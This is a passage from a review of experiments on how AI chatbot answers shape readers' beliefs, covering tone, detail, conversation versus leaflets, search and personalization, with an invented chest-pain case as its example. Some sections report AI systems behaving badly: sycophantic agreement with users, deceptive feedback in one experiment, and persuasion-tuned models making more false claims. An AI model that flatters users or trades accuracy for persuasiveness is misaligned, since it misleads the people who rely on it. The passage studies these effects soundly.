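Wu and colleagues varied the answer's level of detail and tone. For each claim, they prepared versions with little detail (one citation, one key fact and at most one statistic) and with more (at least two of each). They presented each version in a hedged tone ("I'm not sure"), a neutral one and an assertive one ("Undoubtedly"), without changing the content.

Tone affected belief switches (crossing the midpoint) and belief shifts (moving toward the AI's position) differently.

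| Tone | Average shift toward the AI | Trials in which people moved away from the AI | Switching sides, compared with a hedged tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 points | 22.7% | – |
| Neutral | 15.6 points | 17.6% | About twice the odds |
| Assertive | 13.2 points | 17.5% | No significant difference |

Assertive answers moved people's ratings more than hedged ones, but they did not reliably get people who disagreed to switch sides. Wu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence puts some readers off. Participants hardly noticed the difference, and rated the influence of neutral answers at 63 out of 100 and assertive answers at 62.

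The neutral tone, the most persuasive in the experiment, was also the language model's default when it had no instructions about confidence. A developer who wanted a chatbot to persuade less would therefore have to change how it normally writes, not just remove words like "undoubtedly".

Among hedged answers, the more detailed version multiplied the odds of a switch by about 2.4 and added 3.7 points to the shift. The effects of detail and tone did not significantly depend on each other. People who started out unsure shifted more than people with firm views. The patient probably would too, since she had no theory of her own.

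Some of this movement is not persuasion in the usual sense. Participants misidentified which side the AI was on in about one trial in ten, which explains many of the cases in which they seemed to move against it. The sample was also receptive to AI. About 94% of participants reported at least moderate trust in it, and the researchers excluded ten people who got fewer than half of the factual claims right. The AI was right about all of these claims, so the exclusions mostly removed people who had not followed it.

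For the same reason, the effect of detail in the factual task does not show that readers are gullible. Two sources and two relevant facts are better evidence than one of each, so a sensible reader should change their view more. Testing whether detail also persuades when it adds no real evidence requires an experiment in which some of the answers are wrong.

### Longer explanations of right and wrong answers

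In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 participants multiple-choice or trivia questions, each with a language model's answer, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was correct. The models, all now old, were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini. They correctly answered between 50% and 63% of the questions selected for the study.

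In the experiments on length, 179 of the participants saw answers in three forms. The shortest had a median of nine words and gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure". The short explanations added a reason in 24 to 34 words, and the long ones had 64 to 115 words. Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in those with long explanations. The Bayes factor for the difference between long and short explanations was 25, which means the data were 25 times as likely if long explanations raised confidence above short ones as if they did not.

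The extra words did not help people judge which answers were right. In a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, participants were more confident in the correct one 57% of the time when they saw no explanation and 54% of the time when they saw a long one. Guessing would give 50%. The Bayes factor favored no real difference between the two conditions by about four to one.

In the worked example of the ten claims, the patient should have ignored the number of supporting claims if the chatbot would have produced them whether or not she had reflux. Steyvers and colleagues created almost exactly this situation. They requested long explanations for both right and wrong answers, so length was not evidence of accuracy (its likelihood ratio was about 1). Longer explanations still raised participants' confidence in the answers.

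Participants had little relevant knowledge of their own. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39% of those same cases.

The models had useful information that their explanations did not convey. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and these probabilities favored the correct answer over the incorrect one about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations favored the correct answer only 59% to 60% of the time. Participants lowered their confidence when an explanation included "I am not sure." When Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's probability, people judged the answers better. These cases were selected from existing data, so no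 participant used a chatbot that hedged in this way.

Newer models answer far more of such questions correctly, so high confidence is more reasonable. But this greater accuracy does not make a long explanation better evidence than a short one for the same answer.

### Readers who noticed bad medical advice

The strongest evidence that readers can often recognise inaccurate AI answers comes from medicine. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 adults, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short chatbot answers about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and fever in a child. On a seven-point scale, participants trusted inaccurate advice about two points less than accurate advice. Depending on the answer, 62% to 87% of participants judged accurate advice to be accurate, while 11% to 36% judged inaccurate advice to be accurate.

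Tone seemed to matter little. Participants' ratings of how confident the chatbot sounded varied more with the accuracy of its advice than with its wording. The five inaccurate answers had average ratings between 3.9 and 4.3, and the ten accurate ones between 4.8 and 5.8, with hedged and assertive answers in both groups. People may think advice sounds confident because they already find it convincing. If so, studies that relate readers' ratings of an AI's confidence to their trust in it may have cause and effect reversed.

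Disclaimers had no consistent effect. Depending on the scenario, between 50% and 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion after an answer with a disclaimer, and between 41% and 88% after an answer without one.

Two of the inaccurate answers suggest why some errors are easier to catch. Only 11% accepted the one that told a user to ignore the symptom because "Heartburn is never dangerous", but 36% accepted one that blamed a headache with visual disturbance on eye strain or dehydration. Many people know that the sweeping dismissal of heartburn is false, while the headache answer offers an ordinary cause, as the chatbot did in the invented case. The patient's chance of noticing the error in that case may therefore be closer to that of the people who read the headache answer, but two answers on different symptoms can't establish this.

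There are also reasons to be cautious about the size of the gap in trust. Denecke and Gabarron decided which answers were accurate without a clinician's review. Every participant saw the scenarios in the same order, and the researchers did not test every combination of accuracy, tone and disclaimers, so the separate effect of each is uncertain. Some of the accurate answers also told users to see a doctor or go to an emergency room, so a participant could do well by approving of cautious answers, without knowing any medicine.

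Readers were much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), an experiment on ways of showing how reliable a chatbot's answers are. Before participants learned which answers were correct, they rated correct ones 3.78 for accuracy on average and incorrect ones 3.63, a difference of only *d* = 0.16. They rated medical answers as less accurate than answers about gardening or mathematics, so they may be warier of chatbots on medical questions.

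These results are compatible if readers catch errors that conflict with what they know and miss the rest. Most adults know that a child's high fever needs attention, but few can check a physics answer or tell reflux from heart trouble by a description of the pain. Expert correction matters most when only an expert would catch the error.

### Whether fluency has an effect of its own

Many writers blame the smoothness of AI prose. *When fluency outpaces provenance* argues that readers can mistake coherence, specificity and a confident tone for good evidence. Research on processing fluency makes this plausible. A direct test would vary how easy an answer is to read while keeping its length and claims the same. None of the experiments described so far did that. Danry and colleagues' explanations added both words and claims to a bare label. Wu and colleagues' detailed answers had more facts, more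 figures and more citations, and Steyvers and colleagues' longer explanations had room for more reasons.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, wrote polished fabrications, such as a history of silk under an invented Hua Dynasty, and matched them to accurate summaries in length, tone and scholarly style. When the texts had no label, readers rated the fabrications 6.28 out of 10 for truth and the accurate summaries 5.78, a difference that could be due to chance. One of the 81 participants said they judged by "how the text was worded and flowed". But all the texts were fluent, so the experiment cannot show whether clumsier writing would have made readers more suspicious. Also, the unlabeled accurate summary was always about quantum computing, while the fabrications were about silk and matcha tea. If people find quantum computing harder to believe, this could have hidden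 some ability to tell true from false.

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments in which 1,222 people received the same information as a video of a chatbot typing, speech from a voice assistant, or a page in an online encyclopedia. The information on half of the topics contained errors. People distinguished accurate from inaccurate information better with the encyclopedia page than with speech. They also did better with the page than with the typing chatbot, but only in the second experiment.

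Participants found the page and the chatbot's text about equally easy to understand, so ease of reading is unlikely to explain that difference. But they had a stronger sense that they were dealing with an intelligent being when they read the chatbot's text. A chatbot's text may therefore gain some credibility because it seems to come from someone.

The closest test of simple language comes from science writing. *From complexity to clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) compared summaries that scientists had written for general readers with simpler ones that GPT-4 wrote from the same papers' abstracts. In the experiment, 274 readers saw summaries from five pairs chosen because they differed most in their use of common words. They rated the writers of the simpler versions as more credible and trustworthy, but less intelligent. This fits the theory, but the two versions may have differed in content as well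 as style. Readers were also told to judge the writers by how the summaries were written, and they could think well of a clear writer without believing the claims.

*Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) found that AI-written explanations were harder to read than human ones and slightly less certain in tone. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), readers found scientific texts more credible after AI had repeatedly relayed them, whether the originals were hedged or assertive. Readers' intentions to act did not change accordingly.

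Statistical adjustment has not settled the matter either. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of conversations, neither the length nor the readability of the chatbot's answers predicted how much people changed their minds, but both varied along with the features being tested. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that complex language did not fully account for AI's advantage over human persuaders. Comparisons of doctors' answers with AI answers don't isolate the effect of style, because the answers differ in many other ways. There is therefore better evidence that explanations and detail change beliefs than that fluency does, but no study has yet separated the effect of explanations or detail from that of the number of claims.

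### Ratings taken before any correction

Participants in these experiments gave their ratings within minutes of reading the answer, and no expert then contradicted it. At the end of their study, Danry and colleagues told participants that some of the AI's feedback had been deceptive, much as Anderson and colleagues told their students that the firefighters were made up. This disclosure could have served as a test of correction, but Danry and colleagues report no ratings of the headlines after it, so it is unknown how much of the belief remained.

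Belief ratings taken immediately after an AI's answer could badly understate an explanation's effect. Suppose a wrong label raises belief in a false headline by 18 points and a wrong label with an explanation raises it by 26, roughly the increases in Danry and colleagues' experiment. An expert then says the AI was wrong. If this correction removes the belief people accepted on the AI's word but leaves what the explanation added, people who saw only the label return to their baseline. Those who also saw the explanation keep the 8 points it added, or 31% of their original increase.

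The opposite could also happen, because an explanation, unlike a bare label, gives the expert facts and inferences to challenge. If one of these is wrong, an expert who points this out may discredit the AI's verdict along with its reasons, and the retained share could then be lower with an explanation than without one. The effect of tone is similarly uncertain. Hedged answers persuaded people less, but a chatbot that said "undoubtedly" may lose much more credibility when a doctor disagrees than one that said "I'm not sure".

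## Experiments on conversation and personalization, with leaflets as the comparison

When the patient in the invented case objected that the burning had come on while she was climbing, the chatbot answered her. A leaflet, meaning any fixed text that is the same for everyone, could not have done that. Researchers can measure how much this matters by giving some people a conversation and others a text on the same subject. In several such experiments, conversation persuaded people more, but it sometimes had no advantage over a good leaflet.

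### Nine minutes of conversation against 200 words

The largest project of this sort is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, in which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, before and after chatting with one of 19 language models. The models were instructed to persuade them of a set position on one of 707 issues. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion as the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

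Other participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead. A message written by GPT-4o raised agreement by 6.1 percentage points, and a conversation with GPT-4o raised it by 2.94 points more. With GPT-4.5, the message raised agreement by 6.9 points and a conversation added 3.60. The paper reports that conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, although 2.94 is 48% of 6.1. For both models, the message raised agreement about two thirds as much as a conversation did.

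Part of the chat's lead may come from its length rather than the back-and-forth, since seven turns leave room for far more facts and arguments than 200 words do.

A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. The researchers had not corrected anyone in the meantime, so any study of correction has to allow for this ordinary fading. If 40% of the change remained, a patient whom a chatbot had moved from 40 to 70 would be back at 52 after a month without seeing a doctor.

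The 36% to 42% is also the share of the conversation's total effect, compared with no conversation, that survived. The share of its lead over the static message that survived could be larger or smaller.

These were opinions about policy, which an expert can seldom show to be simply false. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* (2026) advises against extending effect sizes from other political experiments to health, and the same caution applies here. A person with chest pain has more at stake than someone paid to discuss taxation with a chatbot, and may have no settled view to defend.

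### Facts, and how many of them were true

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what made some conversations more persuasive than others by giving each model one of eight sets of instructions, chosen at random. Telling the models simply to be as persuasive as possible produced an effect of 8.34 points. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence produced 10.60 points, more than any other strategy. Two methods from research on human persuasion did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of values the listener already holds, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's own experiences without judging them.

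The researchers then measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims the chatbot made in a conversation. GPT-4o did most of the counting, and its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (*r* = 0.87). Strategies that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions in the project, and 75% among the models with their developers' own training.

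This evidence would be stronger if the researchers had randomized the number of claims. They randomized the instructions instead, and a model instructed to use more facts may also change its tone or its choice of arguments. The correlation between density and persuasion (*r* = 0.77) is also very uncertain, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99, because it is based on only eight strategies. But the same pattern appeared when the researchers changed how they trained the models, and participants' reports of how much they had learned were consistent with it.

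An AI system with web search judged 81% of the claims accurate, and its ratings were close to those of human fact-checkers on a sample. The most persuasive instructions lowered that share. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Several other changes had a similar effect on accuracy.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
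|---|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | +3.50 pp | −12.5 pp |
| Sending whichever reply a second model predicted would persuade most | +2.32 pp | −2.2 pp |
| Training on transcripts of persuasive conversations | No significant change | +4.9 pp |
| Telling the model to use made-up information | No significant change | −2.5 pp |

The last row suggests that the errors were a by-product. Models that made more claims got more of them wrong, but when Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations with the same number of claims, they found no sign that those with more errors were more persuasive.

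The errors matter a great deal to an expert who has to correct the resulting belief. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would produce an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. Among people who disagreed at the start, the effect would be 26.1 points. Each conversation would contain 22.5 claims instead of 5.6, and 30% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16%, which is about seven false claims instead of one. In the earlier worked example, the doctor had time to refute three. A chatbot answering a question about heartburn has no instructions to persuade anyone, so it would probably make fewer than seven false claims, but the patient would have no way of telling which claims were false.

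The most advanced models in the project, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, have since been replaced. Larger models tended to persuade more, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computation used to train them, but the two versions of GPT-4o differed by more than twice that because of later training alone. Newer models may make more claims or fewer errors, so the exact figures are out of date. Some figures also differ slightly in the July 2025 preprint, which has 26.5 points where the later version has 26.1.

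### What the chatbot knows about the person

Personalization can mean choosing arguments to suit someone's age, sex or politics, or it can mean answering the reasons the person gives. A chatbot that knows the patient is fifty-eight might pick an example meant for people her age, which is demographic targeting. Its reply about the stairs answered something she had said, and it could have given that reply without knowing anything else about her.

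*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) provides the best-known evidence for demographic targeting. In the study, 900 people debated social and political questions for ten minutes, each arguing an assigned side against either GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

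GPT-4 did best when it had the personal data. Compared with people who debated a human without such data, its opponents had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with its side. In other words, when GPT-4 and a human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. Without the data, it did not significantly outperform humans.

These figures compare an AI that has personal data with a human who has none, so they combine the effect of the data with the difference between AI and human. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the data's effect. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that effect as statistically significant (*P* = 0.04), but they had made a calculation error. According to their *Author Correction* (2026), the data raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (*P* = 0.07). The experiment therefore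 does not establish that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive, but it does not rule out a large benefit either.

Hackenburg and colleagues could measure personalization far more precisely because they had so many participants. Personalization added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method of personalizing added more than one point. This is compatible with the corrected result from the debates, whose interval includes both small and large effects.

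The two projects also gave the AI different information. In the simplest of Hackenburg and colleagues' methods, the model received the participant's starting rating and a written explanation of it. Their other methods also used nine demographic and political details to train the model or to choose among its possible replies.

The 0.43 points show how little a chatbot gains from knowing someone's reasons before the conversation begins. They don't measure the effect of answering those reasons during the conversation, because even a model that knew nothing about a participant at the start could read what that person typed and respond to it. In the debates, too, GPT-4 could answer its opponent's arguments with or without the personal data.

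Advance information about the reader might matter more for a single message than for a conversation, because the reader has no chance to supply any. Studies of single messages conflict. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no advantage for GPT-4 messages tailored to people's demographic attributes over untargeted ones, even when the tailoring used more attributes. But *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported, from a set of studies with 1,788 participants, that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that testing one model with one way of prompting it could not settle the question, and said they expected later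 experiments to find some benefit.

| Experiment | Format | What the AI knew in advance | Gain over the same AI without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Single message | Demographic attributes | None found |
| Matz and colleagues | Single message | Psychological profile | Significantly more influence |
| Salvi and colleagues | Debate | Six demographic details | 48.7% higher odds, not significant |
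| Hackenburg and colleagues | Conversation | Starting view and stated reasons, sometimes with demographic details | 0.43 pp |

In medicine, personal details can also change which answer is right. The patient's age and the timing of the burning both make a heart problem more likely, so a chatbot that used them well would have sent her to a doctor. In the political experiments, the AI used such details only to argue for a conclusion the researchers had already chosen.

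### Chatbots against real leaflets

A short text that experimenters write for comparison may be easy for a chatbot to outperform. In a 2025 study of vaccination against HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer, Sehgal and colleagues used a stronger comparison, standard public health material, and their chatbots did not outperform it.

One possible reason is that health agencies have been answering questions about this vaccine for years, so their leaflets may already cover most of the worries people would raise with a chatbot. The same may be true of heartburn. One line in a leaflet advising anyone whose burning comes on with effort to see a doctor would have given the patient information that the chatbot's personal answer left out.

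*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) went further and matched the content of the two formats. It tested inoculation, which warns people about misleading content before they see it, on 5,432 registered American voters recruited in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. Some received rebuttals of rumors about voter fraud or faulty voter rolls, and the rest received neutral material about voting. The rebuttals were either articles written by GPT-4o or a conversation with a GPT-4o chatbot, which worked through the same articles and answered questions. Everyone then read two real published articles that made the false claims.

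Belief in the rumors was 0.32 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 10, among people who had received the rebuttals. About a week later, after the election, 4,385 of the participants answered again, and the difference was 0.20 points. People who had received neutral material believed the rumors slightly more after reading the false claims, while those who had received rebuttals believed them slightly less.

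Unlike most experiments on AI persuasion, this one tested how well an AI's explanation holds up when later articles contradict it. But the AI was right and the articles were wrong, which is the reverse of the patient's situation.

Talking with the chatbot did not reduce belief in the rumors more than reading the articles did, contrary to what Linegar and colleagues had predicted. In an analysis with few statistical adjustments, the articles lowered belief by 0.66 points and the chatbot lowered it by 0.29. The difference of 0.37 (standard error 0.19) falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. The chatbot had a somewhat larger estimated effect on confidence in the national election, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

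The comparison has two weaknesses. Only 624 people received articles, because the researchers had assigned about nine in ten to the chatbot. And 31% of the chatbot group sent fewer than three messages, so many of them received little of its content. Excluding everyone who had barely engaged with either format raised the overall effect from 0.32 to 0.46 points, but this doesn't make the formats easier to compare, since people who keep chatting may differ from people who give up. The results also point to a practical drawback of chatbots, which can deliver most of their content only if the user keeps typing.

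Conversation did better in an experiment on psychology myths, such as the belief that people use only 10% of their brains. For *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2025) asked 375 adults to rate 16 myths from 0 to 100 and explain why they believed the one they had rated highest. A third of them then discussed that myth with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model from Anthropic, which knew their reasons and tried to change their minds over three rounds. Another third read a textbook-style passage of similar length on the subject. The rest chatted with the AI about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. These are the average ratings of the people who completed every survey:

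| | Before | Just after | After 10 days | After 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue about the myth | 91.2 | 52.3 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| Textbook passage | 92.7 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| AI dialogue on another topic | 89.1 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 75.4 |

After adjustment for people's starting ratings, the dialogue's lead over the passage was 9.8 points at first, 12.2 after ten days and 8.1 after two months. Corbett and Tangen concluded that the two methods had converged because the two-month difference was not statistically significant. The averages in the table hardly support this, since the gap was 9.9 points just after the session and 9.4 two months later. The adjusted two-month estimate is too imprecise to exclude zero, with an interval from 17.3 points in the dialogue's favor to 1.1 in the passage's.

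In the group that talked about something else, belief in the chosen myths also fell, by nearly 14 points over two months, although nobody had challenged it. The researchers had picked the myth each person rated highest, and people who give an extreme rating once tend to give a more moderate one the next time, a pattern called regression to the mean. Measured against this group, the effect of the AI dialogue shrank from 33 points to 18, and that of the passage from 23 to 9. About two thirds of that shrinkage came from the falling ratings in the comparison group. Among people who had the dialogue or read the passage, belief in the myths rose again by only four or five points.

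In this experiment, the AI had to correct a false belief that people already held, as a doctor would, and it did so better than a text. But the text explained the science and addressed the myth only indirectly, while the AI addressed it directly. A leaflet that named the myth and gave detailed reasons for rejecting it would have followed the advice from research on correction, and might have narrowed the gap.

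### Interaction, facts or fit

A chatbot's advantage over a leaflet could come from the interaction itself, the number of facts, or how well those facts fit the person. No experiment described here varied all three separately.

The number of facts is the explanation with the most evidence, but it may not explain conversation's whole advantage. The conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments contained 5.6 claims on average, which would add 1.7 points at 0.30 points per claim. Talking to GPT-4o beat reading its message by 2.94 points, so the claims could not account for the whole lead even if the message had contained none. This is only a rough check, because GPT-4o may have made more claims than the average model, but conversation may have some other advantage too.

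Tailoring to the person's own reasons is a good candidate explanation, since in Costello, Pennycook and Rand's experiments a single tailored message, with no chance to reply, did not do substantially worse than a dialogue. In the election experiment, people could reply to the chatbot, but it followed a script based on the same articles that the other group read, and it did no better than the articles.

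Conversation may even work against the persuader, because it lets people argue back. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, participants tended to move toward the side they had been assigned to defend, except when they faced GPT-4 with access to their personal data. Anderson and colleagues' students became harder to correct after writing out an explanation, and they may have persuaded themselves in much the same way.

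Some people also use the conversation to dismiss the chatbot. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) discuss transcripts in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. One person told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker."

When a chatbot works better than a leaflet, it is most likely because it supplies more facts that bear on the person's own reasons. The back-and-forth probably helps mainly by revealing those reasons, and knowing someone's age or politics seems to add little. This would explain why good public health material can work about as well as a chatbot on a subject where many people have the same few questions.

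Whether the advantage lasts is less certain. After two months, Corbett and Tangen's tutor had roughly the same lead as at the start, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no lead. In the election experiment, the chatbot had no initial lead in changing belief in the rumors.

None of these experiments followed the AI's persuasion with an expert's correction, so they can't show whether a belief formed in conversation is harder to dislodge than one formed by reading. This is difficult to test because, as Wardle and colleagues point out, each person's replies change what the chatbot says next, so no two conversations are the same. Corbett and Tangen suggest having some people hold a dialogue while others read a script with the same information. In the patient's case, another woman with the same symptom would read the finished conversation, including the exchange about the stairs, and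 both women would then see the same doctor. If people in the patient's position kept more of their belief than the readers did, it would probably be because they had raised the objection themselves and had it answered.

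## Experiments on search engines and on chatbots that agree with the user

Without a chatbot, the patient in the invented case might well have typed her symptom into a search engine. She would have opened a few pages and had to judge which were reliable and which description matched her symptom. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, an eye-tracking study of students, notes that an AI answer saves much of this work but may also cut out the comparing and checking.

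The wording of her question also matters more with a chatbot. A web page about burning in the chest is written for everyone who has it, so it will probably mention the heart whether she searches for "burning after dinner" or "burning on the stairs". A chatbot writes a new answer to each question, so if she mentions only the dinner, she may read only about her stomach.

### Questions that lean one way

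In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, an early comparison, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked 115 Americans to look up a controversial topic, such as universal health care, and write a short essay about it. About a third used a search engine that listed articles. The others used a GPT-4 chatbot that summarized articles, with or without links to them. For each topic, all the systems drew on the same 47 articles but presented them differently.

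The researchers coded whether each question leaned toward the view the person already held, as when a supporter of federal money for sanctuary cities asks about its benefits. The share of leaning questions exceeded the share of opposing ones by 1.5 percentage points among search engine users and by 15 to 16 points among chatbot users. People asked three or four questions each, so the chatbot led to roughly one extra leaning question for every two people. Adding links to the sources made no difference.

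One reason may be that people write to a chatbot in full sentences, which can include their opinions. One participant complained to it about greedy, overpriced colleges and asked whether that, rather than debt forgiveness, was the real issue.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues built chatbots that leaned toward or against the user's view. They recruited 148 more people to use these chatbots and compared those participants with the 75 who had used the neutral chatbots.

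| System | Lean of questions toward own view | Lean of essay toward own view | Change in attitude toward own view (six-point scale) | Agreement with a supporting article minus an opposing one (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 1.5% | 35.4% | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Neutral chatbot | 15.6% | 34.8% | 0.00 | 1.84 |
| Agreeing chatbot | 42.9% | 51.7% | 0.27 | 2.44 |
| Disagreeing chatbot | 12.3% | 15.6% | 0.08 | 1.51 |

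The last column shows the closest thing to a test of resistance to correction in the research on search. After searching, all participants read two new articles, one on each side of the question. Neutral chatbots had not changed people's stated views or made their essays more one-sided than a search engine did. But people who had used these chatbots favored the article on their own side about twice as much as people who had used a search engine. Similarly, a patient could be no more convinced of their view after using a chatbot and still consider the doctor's view less fairly.

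This evidence has several limits. Sharma and colleagues report only the difference between the two articles for each system, so the chatbot users may have liked the supporting article more without judging the opposing one more harshly. The articles argued about policy rather than correcting a chatbot's mistake. The groups in the first experiment had only about 40 people each. In the second, the neutral group had taken part earlier, so the researchers did not randomly assign people between it and the leaning chatbots.

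Search engine users also favored their own side when choosing what to open, clicking on an average of 4.5 supporting articles and 3.3 opposing ones. Chatbot users spent 117 seconds reading answers that supported their view and 79 seconds reading answers that opposed it. The supporting side therefore got just under 60% of the clicks in search and of the reading time with chatbots. Counting only the questions that lean to one side leaves out which search results people open, so it probably exaggerates how much more balanced search is.

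### What people learn from a summary

A patient who reads several web pages might also understand her symptom better than one who reads a single AI answer. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, compared the two tools in seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People learned about a topic through web search or a chatbot and then wrote advice for a friend. The chatbot group came away with shallower knowledge. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* reports that some of the tests gave both groups identical facts, so getting less information does not fully explain the difference.

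The people who had used AI wrote advice that was shorter, less factual and more generic. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that in one experiment, 1,501 other people rated the advice without knowing where it came from. They found the advice based on AI less helpful and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. Melumad and Yun's explanation is that people who work from links have to find the information and put it together themselves.

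Nobody corrected the participants afterward, so it isn't clear which group would have been easier to correct. Someone who pieces together an account from several pages resembles the students in the firefighter experiment who wrote their own explanations and were the hardest to correct. If the same process is at work, a belief formed from a chatbot's summary should be easier to correct than one formed by searching. On the other hand, one of the pages might have warned about burning that comes on with effort, and the doctor's correction would then fit with something the patient had already read.

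How much people think they know may matter too. *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, Melumad's summary of the work, reports that people who used AI felt they had learned less than those who used web search. That counts against the idea that chatbots make people more overconfident than search does. An AI explanation could still make people feel more knowledgeable than no explanation would, as it may have done in Danry and colleagues' experiment with news headlines.

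PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* reports that the participants were paid regardless of the quality of their advice. Someone worried about her own chest might question a chatbot more closely, or read more pages, than someone writing advice for an imaginary friend.

### Ten medical scenarios

The most relevant comparison for the patient's case is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 British adults to imagine having symptoms, such as a sudden severe headache on a night out. Participants chose what kind of care they needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they had considered. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which are now old models. The control group used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or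 the National Health Service website.

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming at least one relevant condition. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right kind of care, which they did only about 43% of the time. When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%.

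Some of the loss happened because participants left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. Two participants with the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one of them mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. The chatbot told that person to seek emergency care and advised the other to lie down in a dark room. Several participants asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptom could be related to stress, which limited what the chatbot could usefully answer.

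People also failed to use good suggestions when they got them. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, about twice as often as participants included one in their final answers. The chatbots named 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 39% were correct, which is hardly better than choosing at random from the chatbots' suggestions.

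This does not fit well with the idea that a chatbot's explanation takes over the user's mind. Many of these participants did not adopt the explanation even when it was correct. Users of GPT-4o and Llama 3 were about as confident in their choice of care as the control group, and users of Command R+ were less confident. As far as confidence can show, a doctor who saw these participants next would not have found them especially stubborn.

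No doctor saw the participants afterward, so the experiment could not measure how well their mistakes would have survived a correction. The symptoms were also imaginary, and the typical chatbot offered more than one possible cause, whereas the patient in the invented case got a single explanation that seemed to cover everything. The control group's experience might also be different today, because Bean and colleagues collected their data in late 2024, when AI summaries at the top of search results were in limited use.

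### What a chatbot's agreement does

The patient in the invented case had no theory of her own when she started typing. Many people do, and they ask questions like "It's just heartburn, isn't it?", which invite sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether movies are getting longer or it just seems that way. The chatbot will probably agree that they are getting longer, and it will probably also agree with someone who asks whether they are getting shorter. The paper attributes this partly to training that rewards a model for answers people like.

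Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments on agreement about personal conflicts. In the first two, a total of 1,605 participants imagined being in a dispute in which most outsiders had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

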